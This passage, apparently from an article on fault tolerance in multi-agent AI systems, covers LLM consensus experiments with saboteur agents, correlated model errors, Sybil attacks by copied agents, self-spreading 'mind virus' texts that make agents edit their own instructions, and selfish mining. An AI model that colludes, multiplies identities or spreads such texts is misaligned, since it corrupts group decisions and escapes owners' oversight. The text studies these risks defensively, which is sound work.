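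The same difficulty arises with any input from outside the group. Lamport and colleagues note that if a broken sensor supplies a meaningless reading, their solution ensures only that every processor uses the same reading. In the file server that Castro and Liskov built, a faulty user can write garbage to a shared file, and the machines will all store the same garbage. Their main protection is access control, which limits what each user may change and lets the service withdraw a user's permissions. The one-third limit does not protect secrets either, because a single faulty machine can leak everything it stores.

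Honest agents can also be misaligned. If 80 of the hundred agents shared a hidden preference for an overpriced supplier, they could vote for it and win without breaking any rules, so their behavior would not count as a fault under the protocol.

### Language models as voters

The theorems also assume that honest agents carry out the procedure exactly, which language models may not do. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of language-model agents could settle on a number. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, all agents proposed a number with a short justification, read the others' proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of all the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The consensus counted as valid if all the honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started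 with it.

The agents had no reason to prefer any number, and none of them was an adversary in the first 600 runs, but only 41.6 per cent of those runs ended in valid consensus. Groups running the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs, compared with 15.8 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. Success fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen. When the instructions included a warning that Byzantine agents might be present, the larger model succeeded in 59.1 per cent of runs. Without the warning, it succeeded in 75.4 per cent and took half as long.

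A few lines of ordinary code could have solved this version of the task in one round, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. The agents were given no such rule and were instructed to look at what most others were proposing and suggest a value that would help the group agree. The experiment therefore measured whether agreement emerges from conversation, and its low success rate is not evidence against agreement protocols. If anything, it is a reason to use one, with conventional software exchanging and counting the votes while the language models only decide how to vote. Having the models carry out the requests themselves would be harder to reconcile with a design like Castro and Liskov's, which requires every machine to produce the same output from the same input.

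Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, with 25 runs for each number. All the agents used Qwen3-14B. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the rate of agreement. Nearly all the additional failures were losses of liveness, in which the run reached the time limit. Runs that lost safety by ending with an invalid result remained rare.

Two features of the design made that outcome likely. The saboteurs were told to prevent agreement and won if time ran out, so they had no particular reason to steer the group towards a number of their own. The stopping rule also counted their votes. Without saboteurs, six of the eight honest agents must vote to stop. One saboteur that never votes to stop leaves that number at six, but two raise it to seven and three or four to all eight. A saboteur that wanted a particular supplier to win would behave differently,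 and this experiment gives little indication of how often it would succeed.

The saboteurs had to send the same message to everyone, and in this respect their task was harder than that of the liars in the theorems. When all agents hear the same broadcasts, agreement is trivial as long as fewer than half of them are adversaries, because everyone can announce a value and the honest agents can take the majority (lecture notes for *CMSC 858K — Advanced Topics in Cryptography*, University of Maryland). So the groups struggled in an easier setting than the one for which Pease and colleagues derived the one-third limit. Still, Berdoz and colleagues tested only one saboteur strategy and two fairly small models from one family, and the large gap between the two models' results suggests that stronger models might do considerably better.

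### Good answers with six of seven agents "malicious"

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results that seem to conflict with the one-third limit on faulty agents. Groups of seven language-model agents, six of them (85.7 per cent) labelled malicious, answered school mathematics problems and questions that test whether a model can tell harmless requests from harmful ones. With the better of two methods for combining answers, the group's final answer was right every time.

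The malicious agents, however, were weaker models rather than liars. In one set of tests, GPT-4o-mini was the honest agent and GPT-3.5-turbo played the malicious ones. In the other, LLaMA3.1-8B was honest and LLaMA3-8B was malicious. In the prompts they list, Zheng and colleagues ask for a helpful answer and do not tell any agent to deceive. For each task, they picked ten questions on which the stronger model tended to do well and the weaker one badly.

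Even then, the weaker models were often right. In one mathematics test with the GPT models, where every agent could communicate with every other, 49 of the 70 initial answers (70 per cent) were correct. The honest agent gave only ten answers, so the supposedly malicious agents must have given at least 39 correct ones.

The groups chose between answers by confidence. In the simpler method, each agent stated its confidence from 0 to 1. Agents adopted the answers of more confident neighbours, and the group chose the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. This gave the right result on 90 per cent of the mathematics problems but only 30 per cent of the safety questions. Zheng and colleagues used the more successful method with the LLaMA models. It estimated confidence from a model's internal activity, using a classifier trained to distinguish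 correct answers from incorrect ones. One answer in seven was correct at the start, and the classifier identified it.

These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns agreement among honest agents, whereas this experiment measured whether the group's answer was correct. With six malicious agents out of seven, the one honest agent has no other honest agent to agree with. Lamport and colleagues call the problem vacuous when there are fewer than *f* + 2 generals, which for six traitors means fewer than eight. A capable model can also solve a mathematics problem on its own, but an agent has to rely on messages to learn how another agent voted.

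The method could still be useful against broken agents, whose errors may come with signs of uncertainty. Against a hostile agent, the simpler version could do worse than an ordinary majority vote. If six honest agents are 95 per cent confident in the right answer and one liar claims to be 100 per cent confident in a wrong one, the six adopt the liar's answer. Reading internal activity makes this kind of lie harder, but only if the group can trust the readings. In a market of agents with different owners, the hostile agent's readings would come from a machine that its owner controls.

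## Shared flaws, copied identities and infection

An agreement protocol works only while the number of faulty agents stays within the fault budget, and the protocol does not enforce that limit. Suppose a group of ten agents can tolerate three faulty members, the most that the one-third bound allows, and each agent has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty. If faults are independent, four or more agents will be faulty about 0.1 per cent of the time. If all ten run on the same model and the fault is a flaw in that model, all ten will be faulty 5 per cent of the time. The shared flaw makes exceeding the budget about fifty times more likely, even though each agent is as reliable as before.

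A shared flaw can have this effect even if it causes only some of the faults. If it is triggered 1 per cent of the time and the rest of each agent's 5 per cent risk is independent, the group still exceeds its budget slightly more than 1 per cent of the time.

Using several models, the obvious remedy, can make matters worse. In the figures below, each model is assumed to have a 5 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, and to affect every agent running on it when it fails.

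| Models | Agents on each model | Chance that more than three agents fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 5, 5 | 9.8% |
| 4 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 2 on each | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1 on each | 0.1% |

With two models, the failure of either one exceeds the budget. Diversity starts to help once no model runs more than three agents. Four models then do slightly better than five, because any two model failures exceed the budget in both cases and there are more possible pairs among five models.

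### Programs that fail together

The table assumes that different models fail independently. Software engineers made a similar assumption in N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the majority output is used. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted.

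Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But on some cases, eight programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the chance of this happening once in a million cases would have been less than one in a billion. One likely reason is that some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. The students gave very similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble.

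Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. The result rules out independence for these programs, but several versions may still be better than one. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work in which Hatton found useful reliability gains even without independence.

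Such gains are hard to measure where they matter most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish independence for systems that must almost never fail, because their joint failures would be too rare to count. The same difficulty would arise for a group of AI agents whose joint failure would be a catastrophe.

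### Errors that language models share

Language models often get hard questions wrong, so their shared errors are easier to measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder to build a reliable voting group from the best models available.

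Shared errors also weaken supervision. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree on them more than a third of the time. Answer keys are also imperfect. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six cases in which four models agreed on an answer that the grading rejected. In two, the models were right but had written the answer in a different form.

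Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that 38 models shared errors more often than chance would explain across ten sets of benchmark questions, even after correcting for tempting wrong options, based on how often other models chose them. They also estimated how differently each pair of models produces text by measuring how much space a compression program saves when it compresses their outputs together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess shared error was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, which is 48 per cent lower. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers were almost unrelated to shared error (0.141 against 0.139). Choosing models that write differently might therefore remove about half of the excess, although this comparison does not prove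 that the dissimilarity causes the reduction.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2 per cent, about 2.5 times what the pairwise correlations would predict, though 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

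### How much a mixed group gains

A simple formula in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the number of independent votes that *K* correlated votes are worth. If the correlation between any two voters being right is *c*, the number is

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*c*).

As *K* grows, this approaches 1/*c*. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models had a correlation of about 0.52, making them equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluators. At the same correlation, a hundred agents would be equivalent to 1.9, and adding more would never raise that to two. The measured correlation may include cases where the models agreed because they were all right, so the models' errors could be more independent than these figures suggest.

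Majority voting can fail when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but those that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. In *ClinEdge* (2026), which tested seven AI systems on difficult medical cases, a majority chose the same wrong option in 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases.

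Different models also offer little protection if they all rely on the same bad evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three reviewers, two of whom must approve an action. When their shared evidence was faulty, they approved unsafe actions 97.3 per cent of the time. Changing only the reviewers' model labels lowered the figure to just 96.8 per cent, while giving them separate sources of evidence cut it to 6.7 per cent. The simulation was programmed to make evidence decisive, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how real models behave. Purchasing agents built by different companies would be similarly vulnerable if they all read the same fake reviews.

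*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a second budget for agents that follow the protocol but approve the same invalid action. The quorum must then exceed the number of liars and mistaken agents combined. In a group of 100 with a quorum of 67, five liars would need 62 honest agents to make the same mistake, which is unlikely if errors are independent but quite possible if 80 of the agents share a model. Raising the quorum reduces this risk but weakens liveness, since a few agents that reject valid actions or fail to answer can then block a decision. He and Yu argue that adding agents helps only if it measurably reduces shared errors, and that using different brands is not evidence that it does.

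### One operator with many votes

A fault budget counts identities, but one attacker may control several of them. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked how a computer can tell whether two others are distinct when it knows them only through their messages. A trusted authority could certify each one. Without one, the only direct proof is a task that a single machine could not do alone, such as solving two puzzles in the time it would need to solve one.

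Douceur showed that such tests fail in several ways. A machine with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can pass as ten members. If the group tests newcomers one after another, a single machine can reuse its resources each time and register any number of identities. If newcomers can instead join when five existing members vouch for them, five faulty members can vouch for any number of invented identities. Even one faulty machine with ordinary resources can gain extra identities if members run their tests at different times. Among 95 honest members, it could present a different name to each group of five and obtain 19 identities.

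These extra identities quickly push the faulty share of votes above what the system can tolerate. If the five misaligned purchasing agents take ten identities each, they hold 50 of 145 votes, more than a third. With twenty each, they hold 100 of 195 votes and can outvote the honest agents. According to Douceur, a system that tolerates a faulty share φ of identities tolerates only a share φ/*g* of faulty members when each can present *g* identities. With a limit of one third and ten identities each, the system tolerates 3.3 per cent of members being faulty. The exact figure is about 4.8 per cent, because the extra identities also increase the total number of votes.

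This attack is especially cheap with AI agents because an owner can start another copy for little more than the price of the computing it uses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human principals, an average of nearly 90 each. A vote that weighted every agent equally would give the most power to whoever ran the most copies, though owning many agents is not in itself an attack.

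### What an agent's identity would have to prove

"Proof of personhood" schemes for human voters use biometrics or social ties to check that each account belongs to a different person. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that neither method works for agents, which have no bodies and can be copied very easily. It adds that no current standard allows AI voters to be counted as distinct.

One alternative is to identify the owner. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a verified legal entity, which gives each new identity a real-world cost. For voting, the group would also have to count owners instead of agents, or limit each owner's votes. Even then, a fraudster could register several companies, so the scheme would only be as strong as the checks on who controls them.

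Other defences use the pattern of trust between members. *Identity Amortization* (2026) describes methods that look for large clusters of identities with few links to honest members, since an attacker can invent accounts more easily than it can win other people's trust. It also examines what each additional identity costs the attacker. This matters because a fee or a computer that many identities can share is a weak deterrent, even if it is expensive for the first one.

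An identity scheme must also establish which software is running. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that hundreds of copies could present the same valid credential at once. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) adds the threats of someone replacing the registered model with a malicious one, owners denying responsibility for their agents, and agents exceeding their permissions. An adequate scheme would therefore have to link each credential to one running copy of a known model, one accountable owner and a definite set of permissions.

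Even all of this would not show whether an agent still serves its principal. *AI Identity* explains that an agent's credentials remain valid after an attacker changes its instructions. The attacker then gains a genuine vote without registering anything.

### When one compromised agent compromises others

A compromised agent may pass the attack on to others. Suppose it meets *k* other agents before its owner repairs it, and infects each with probability *p*. It infects *kp* others on average. The infection can keep growing only if *kp* is greater than 1. Otherwise it dies out.

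With 100 purchasing agents, meeting this condition is nearly equivalent to staying within the fault budget of 33. In a standard epidemic model with random contacts, five compromised agents eventually become about 9 if each infects 0.5 others on average, about 22 if each infects 0.9, and about 81 if each infects two.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how readily language-model agents infect one another through ordinary messages. They searched automatically for texts that made an agent adopt a belief or carry out an action, and then pass the text on. In one experiment, an agent seeded with such a text joined five others on a programming project. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones. A belief in the supremacy of AI over humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running GPT-5.4,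 Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. When the seeded agent could reach the others only through an intermediary, few became infected.

A second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents exchanged messages, then lost their memory of the conversation and kept only their files. Any newly infected agent then met an uninfected one. For the texts that triggered actions, the first agent infected its partner 61 per cent of the time. Later agents did so 55 per cent of the time if the text had entered their standing instructions, which they could edit, and 17 per cent of the time if it was only in another file. Since 88 per cent of infections reached the standing instructions, the average for later agents was about 50 per cent. At that rate, an infection would grow if each agent met more than two others.

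The texts that spread beliefs were less stable. Agents often reworded them, and after several steps some texts were still spreading but had lost most of the original belief. An attacker who wants a hundred agents to favour one supplier needs them to preserve the message as well as pass it on.

### The effect of a short warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues then added a paragraph to the agents' instructions, warning them about ideas that promote their own spread. This stopped the action texts almost completely. The automated search tested more than 150 texts on warned agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond the first new agent. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to delete the text.

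The warning worked so well partly because the successful texts contained open requests to be passed on, which agents had been warned to look for. Papadopoulos and colleagues do not rule out that subtler texts could get past it. In an open market, enough owners would also have to agree to use the warning. If each infected agent meets ten others and infects half of the unwarned ones, more than 80 per cent of the population must have the warning for the average number of new infections per infected agent to fall below one.

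Using different models may protect more against infection than against shared errors, because the models differed so much in susceptibility. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action texts. Even when its own instructions contained one, it removed the text and warned its partner. If half the population ran on such a model and contacts were random, the average number of new infections would halve. But capability alone did not predict resistance, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to these texts as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

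Outside the laboratory, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to start such infections in Moltbook posts up to March 2026, but probably none succeeded. In the clearest case, seven accounts that posted at the same regular intervals produced most of the messages. Some other agents joined in, but activity stopped soon after those seven did. The automated search also failed on a local copy of the site, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message. It achieved moderate spread there only when combined with conventional malware.

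Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk of infection real but currently limited, partly because attackers often have easier methods. For example, agents working on a project may share one computer, so an attacker who compromises any of them gains access to it. Infection is more useful when the target has special permissions and outsiders cannot contact it directly. It would also be hard to reverse in a large network, because owners would have to reset most of the infected agents at about the same time, or make them immune, to keep the others from reinfecting them.

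## Honest majorities by computing power or money

Computers, electricity and money are harder to multiply than identities, so a network that anyone may join can measure participants' resources instead of counting identities. In such a network, according to *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024), nobody knows who the participants are or how many there are, they come and go without notice, and one may pose as many. Any guarantee therefore has to assume a limit on the attacker's share of some scarce resource, rather than on the number of dishonest participants.

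Nakamoto designed the digital currency Bitcoin for these conditions. In *Bitcoin* (2008), Nakamoto rejected one vote per internet address, because anyone with many addresses could subvert it, and proposed something close to one vote per processor. Computers called miners gather recent payments into a block and compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error. A miner that makes twice as many guesses per second is twice as likely to solve it first, and the winner receives new coins. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, which links the blocks in a chain, so anyone who alters an old block has to redo the work for it and for every later block.

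Miners vote for a block by building on it, and the rule is to build on the longest chain. If two miners solve the puzzle at about the same time, the chain splits into two branches, and the other miners build on whichever block reached them first. When one branch becomes longer, everyone switches to it, and miners earn nothing for blocks on the other branch. Honest miners are those who follow these rules. As long as they have more computing power than an attacker, their chain grows faster on average.

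Unlike a vote settled by a quorum, a decision reached this way is never quite final. A longer branch can in principle replace any block, so a payment only becomes harder to reverse as more blocks follow it.

### The chance that an attacker catches up

Suppose a misaligned purchasing agent pays a supplier, waits for the goods, and then publishes a longer branch in which the money went back to itself. Let *q* be its share of the computing power and *p* = 1 − *q* the honest share. Each new block moves the agent's branch one block closer to the honest branch with probability *q* and one block further behind with probability *p*. If *q* is less than *p*, the probability that an agent *z* blocks behind ever catches up is (*q*/*p*)^*z*.

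The supplier doesn't know how far behind the attacker is, because the attacker has been building its branch in secret while the supplier waited for *z* blocks to follow the payment. Nakamoto treats the number of secret blocks, *k*, as a Poisson variable with mean λ = *zq*/*p*, and averages over the possibilities. The chance of success is

*P* = 1 − Σ (λ^*k* e^(−λ) / *k*!) × (1 − (*q*/*p*)^(*z* − *k*)), summed from *k* = 0 to *k* = *z*.

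An attacker with 10 per cent of the computing power succeeds against a six-block wait about once in 4,100 attempts. With 30 per cent, it succeeds against a ten-block wait about once in 24 attempts. To keep the risk below 0.1 per cent, the supplier has to wait for 5 blocks against an attacker with 10 per cent, 24 against one with 30 per cent, and 340 against one with 45 per cent. At Bitcoin's average of ten minutes per block, 340 blocks take more than two days. An attacker with half the power or more always catches up eventually.

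These odds are for a single attempt. Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, point out that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. The cost of failure deters the attacker, who forgoes the reward for every block mined on a losing branch.

### How a minority can profit by withholding blocks

Nakamoto's calculation takes the honest majority as given. The usual reason for expecting one was that each miner would earn in proportion to its computing power and could gain nothing by deviating. Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed that this is wrong. A pool, which is a group of miners that act together and divide their rewards, can earn more than its share by a strategy they call selfish mining:

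1. The pool finds a block, keeps it secret and starts work on the next one. The honest miners carry on from the old public block.
2. If the honest miners find a block first, the pool immediately releases its own, creating a tie. Some honest miners build on the pool's block and the rest on the honest one. The pool loses its block if the honest branch wins.
3. If the pool finds a second block first, it is two ahead and keeps both secret. While it is more than two ahead, it releases one block for each block the honest miners find.
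4. When the honest miners cut a lead of two to one, the pool releases everything. Its branch is longer, so all the miners switch to it, and the honest miners' work since the split is wasted.

The pool wastes some of its own work too, but the honest miners waste a larger share of theirs. If a pool has 30 per cent of the computing power and honest miners divide evenly in a tie, Eyal and Sirer's formulas imply that only about 79 of every 100 blocks found end up in the chain. The pool loses 4 of its 30 blocks and the honest miners lose 17 of their 70, so the pool's blocks make up 32.7 per cent of the chain.

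At first this costs the pool money, because it collects 26 rewards instead of the 30 it would have earned by mining honestly. But Bitcoin periodically adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that the chain grows by one block every ten minutes. After the adjustment, the pool receives nearly 33 of every 100 rewards.

Whether selfish mining pays depends on the pool's share of computing power, α, and on the fraction of honest miners, γ, who build on the pool's block in a tie. For a pool with less than half the power, it pays if

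α > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ).

| γ | Smallest profitable share | Share of the chain for a pool with 30% of the power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 27.3% |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 32.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 38.1% |

The pool risks losing a block only when it is one block ahead and the honest miners catch up. If every honest miner then builds on the pool's block, the risk disappears, and a pool of any size gains.

Eyal and Sirer thought that an attacker could bring γ close to 1. Miners work on the first block they receive, so a pool could scatter non-mining nodes through the network to pass on its block ahead of the competing one. They proposed that miners choose at random between branches of equal length, which sets γ at 1/2 and the threshold at 1/4.

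Eyal and Sirer also expected selfish mining to spread. Above the threshold, each member's income rises with the size of the pool, so profit-seeking miners would join until the pool had a majority. It could then ignore everyone else's blocks and collect all the rewards. Eyal and Sirer guessed that few miners would refuse out of fairness or concern for the currency. In 2013 some pools already had more than a quarter of the computing power, and the two warned of imminent collapse. Two years later, Sapirshtein and colleagues noted that nobody had yet observed selfish mining in Bitcoin. The formula for when selfish mining is profitable is therefore a poor guide to how soon miners will try it.

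### How far below half the threshold can fall

Sapirshtein and colleagues searched by computer for the best strategy against honest miners. The main difference from Eyal and Sirer's strategy is that an attacker that falls behind sometimes tries to catch up instead of giving up. The gains are modest. With γ at 0, a pool with exactly a third of the power earns 33.7 per cent of the rewards instead of 33.3, so the true threshold is slightly below a third. Under random tie-breaking, the proposed remedy, the threshold falls from 25 to 23.21 per cent. The remedy contributes to this drop because an attacker that produces its block late can still get half of the honest miners to build on it.

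The threshold drops to zero once messages take time to arrive. Delays occasionally cause long accidental splits, and a miner one block behind in such a split would lose a great deal by giving up, so even a small miner does better by trying to catch up. Sapirshtein and colleagues leave open how large this gain is. It could be tiny for a small miner, because long accidental splits are rare.

*Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining* (Sakurai, Nakai and Shudo, 2026) defines the threshold as a share of computing power such that honest mining is a Nash equilibrium if every miner's share is below it. Earlier proofs, for a simpler model, had placed it between 0.308 and 0.455. The new method calculates it to within 0.001 for any given split of honest miners between tied chains. But a Nash equilibrium rules out only gains from deviating alone. Twenty miners with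 2 per cent each would all be far below the threshold, while a pool of the twenty would hold 40 per cent.

An honest majority therefore depends partly on the rules as well as the participants. A fault budget of just under half protects against an attacker that nobody joins. If deviating is profitable with a quarter of the computing power, honest members have a reason to join the attacker long before it reaches half, and the budget may not hold. Selfish mining also removes the cost that limits payment fraud, because a pool that profits from withholding blocks can hide a reversed payment in its secret branch every time at no extra expense.

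### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Researchers have rarely been able to document selfish mining on a large live network. One case is Qubic's 2025 campaign against Monero, a privacy-focused currency. Qubic is a project that directs its members' computers to outside tasks. In July, it attracted miners with extra payments, and its share of Monero's computing power rose above 27 per cent, according to The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* (2025). ForkLog's *Qubic versus Monero* (2025) reports that Qubic claimed on 11 August to have carried out a 51 per cent attack.

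Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, checked this claim. Monero's blocks do not show who mined them, so they combined records from Monero nodes and Qubic's own network with keys that Qubic disclosed at the end of each week. They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic and used its share of blocks to estimate its share of computing power.

| | Qubic's share |
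|---|---|
| Claimed | 51% |
| Highest hourly figures | Briefly above 50% |
| Average over ten periods of apparent selfish mining | 28.3% |
| Average over the whole campaign | 23.4% |

Qubic's share of Monero's computing power never reached 51 per cent over a full day or week, but Qubic still disrupted the network. Miners had to discard more blocks, and splits in the chain grew longer.

The campaign earned Qubic less than honest mining would have. Its blocks tended to reach other miners late, so γ was close to 0 and the threshold was about a third. Qubic had 28.3 per cent of the computing power, for which Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts 24.6 per cent of the chain, and it obtained 25.7 per cent. Monero adjusts its difficulty faster than Bitcoin, which let Qubic recover part of the loss by mining normally between the ten periods. Over those periods and the gaps after them, it still obtained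 11,045 blocks, 4 per cent fewer than the roughly 11,505 that honest mining would have brought.

Qubic's share of the chain exceeded its share of computing power in two of the ten periods, and in both it held slightly more than a third of the power. In three other periods it also held more than a third, but its share of the chain did not exceed its share of power. Poor execution may partly explain this. At eleven points in the chain, Qubic mined two competing blocks on the same predecessor, which wasted its own work.

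A group that cared only about Monero rewards would have had little reason to continue. Qubic, however, used the proceeds to buy back its own token and pay bonuses to miners, and the campaign brought it publicity. Lee and Kim also consider a possible "Goldfinger attack", in which the attacker gains by damaging confidence in the target currency. Prices between 1 August and 17 October show no clear benefit of either kind, as Monero fell by 1 per cent and Qubic's token by 43 per cent. Even so, an agent with an outside motive can accept a loss that, under the profitability formula, would deter an attack.

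Monero's supporters responded by monitoring Qubic's network, reconstructing its secret blocks and trying to publish them early. Qubic then encrypted its messages and began leaving transactions out of the data it sent to its miners, so outsiders could no longer rebuild the blocks in time. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the early releases had affected Qubic's earnings.

### Deposits that an attacker can lose

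Monero could not fine Qubic, because the network did not control the computers that Qubic used. Bitcoin's defenders have suggested two ways an attacker might still lose money. Nakamoto argued that fraud would destroy the value of the attacker's own coins. More recently, others have proposed changing the puzzle after an attack, which would make the attacker's specialised machines worthless. Budish and colleagues note that the evidence for a price collapse is weak, and that both penalties would hurt honest participants as much as the attacker.

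Proof-of-stake networks can target the punishment more precisely. Validators lock up money as a deposit, and their votes count in proportion to it. The network can destroy the deposit of any validator that provably breaks the rules, a penalty called slashing. Ethereum, which moved from computing power to deposits in September 2022, slashes validators for proposing two different blocks for the same slot or casting certain contradictory votes. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) explains that the offender loses its place among the validators and part of its deposit.

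The overlap between quorums provides the proof of guilt. If two rival suppliers each receive a quorum of signed votes, the signatures show which agents voted for both. This evidence may come too late to prevent the conflicting decisions, but the prospect of losing a deposit can still deter an agent that cares about money. That prospect also makes bribery more expensive because, as *STAKESURE* (2024) notes, a validator that takes a bribe loses its deposit if the attack fails.

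Validators are much harder to punish for staying silent than for contradicting themselves, because one that withholds its vote may look the same as one whose messages others have lost or ignored. *Babylon* (2022) proves that, without extra trust assumptions, no proof-of-stake protocol can irrefutably identify who caused a stall, even if messages arrive on time.

*Accountable Liveness* (2025) shows that identification becomes possible under stronger assumptions about the network, and impossible again if delays or the number of attackers exceed certain limits. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the Tendermint agreement protocol, describes the method, in which validators cast additional votes each round and record when every message arrived. These records serve as evidence if a transaction misses its deadline. Ethereum uses a blunter remedy, the inactivity leak, which reduces the deposits of absent validators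 when more than a third are absent. It requires no proof of intent, so a validator with a broken connection can also lose money.

Even a proven offence goes unpunished if the attacker withdraws its deposit first. Budish and colleagues identify three requirements for targeted punishment. The conflicting decisions must leave proof of who was responsible, honest participants must learn of it before the attacker can cash out, and they must then agree on who has lost what. Whether a protocol can guarantee all this depends on the network:

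| Conditions | Attacker's share at which the guarantee becomes impossible |
|---|---|
| Messages arrive within a known time, but honest participants may go offline | 1/2 |
| Honest participants stay online, but delays have no known limit | 1/3 |
| Honest participants stay online and delays have a known limit | 2/3 |

Deposits add no guarantee under the conditions in the first two rows. An attacker below the stated share cannot force conflicting decisions in a well-designed protocol even without deposits, and an attacker at or above that share can escape targeted punishment. Deposits help only when participation is reliable and delays have a known limit. They then make an attack costly for an attacker with between one third and two thirds of the stake. The limit on delays may be days or weeks and may include communication outside the network, which is one reason to make validators wait a long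 time to withdraw their money.

### Agents with unequal computing power or capital

When voting power depends on resources, an AI agent gains no votes by copying itself, because a thousand identities would have to share the same deposit. But the limit on misaligned agents then applies to their wealth instead of their number. If each of the 95 aligned purchasing agents deposits 1 unit, the five misaligned ones reach a third of the total by depositing 9.5 units each. They would need only about 6.3 units each to reach a quarter, the point at which selfish mining becomes profitable under random tie-breaking.

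Computing power is a particularly uncertain basis for votes among AI agents, because they already use it for other work and could redirect it. Qubic's hourly peaks show that averages can be misleading. A group that decides within an hour needs an honest majority during that hour, and an attacker might rent enough capacity to prevent that. Locked deposits change hands more slowly, although a wealthy owner can still buy a large share in advance.

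The calculations for pools could also apply to agents that never agreed to form one. If forty of the hundred agents run on the same model and each works out that withholding blocks is profitable, they might coordinate far more easily than forty strangers. A threshold based on independent decisions would then overstate how large a misaligned minority the system can tolerate.

Speed can be an advantage in agent markets, as it is in Bitcoin. Bitcoin miners who favour the first block they receive give a well-connected attacker an advantage, and the buyers' agents in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market similarly favoured the first proposal they received. Choosing at random between equally good offers would reduce the reward for speed, but it could help a slower attacker, as it could in Bitcoin.

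If a purchasing agent's deposit is slashed, its owner would normally bear the loss, which gives the owner a reason to supervise and repair the agent. The agent itself may be indifferent to the money, especially if an attacker controls it. The network can slash deposits only for offences it can verify from signed messages. An agent that consistently votes for a fraudulent supplier keeps its deposit because it has not signed conflicting messages.

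## Filtering out bad values in a sparse network

Many groups cannot hold a vote in which every agent contacts every other. Each agent communicates with only a few neighbours, yet the group has to converge on a common number, such as a heading for a team of robots or a fair price for a product. The usual method is repeated averaging. In each round, agent *i* replaces its value *x* with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours':

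*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*),

where the weights *w*ᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. If all agents follow this rule and information from at least one of them can reach all the others, they end up with the same value.

A single agent that never changes its value can draw all the others to that value, because they move a little towards it in every round and it never moves towards them. Suppose six robots stand in a ring and each hears every robot except the one opposite. Robots 1 to 5 start with headings of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 degrees, and robot 6 is a deviant that always broadcasts 90. With equal weights, the honest robots' average heading rises from 30 degrees to 47 in two rounds. After twenty rounds they are all within 3 degrees of 90.

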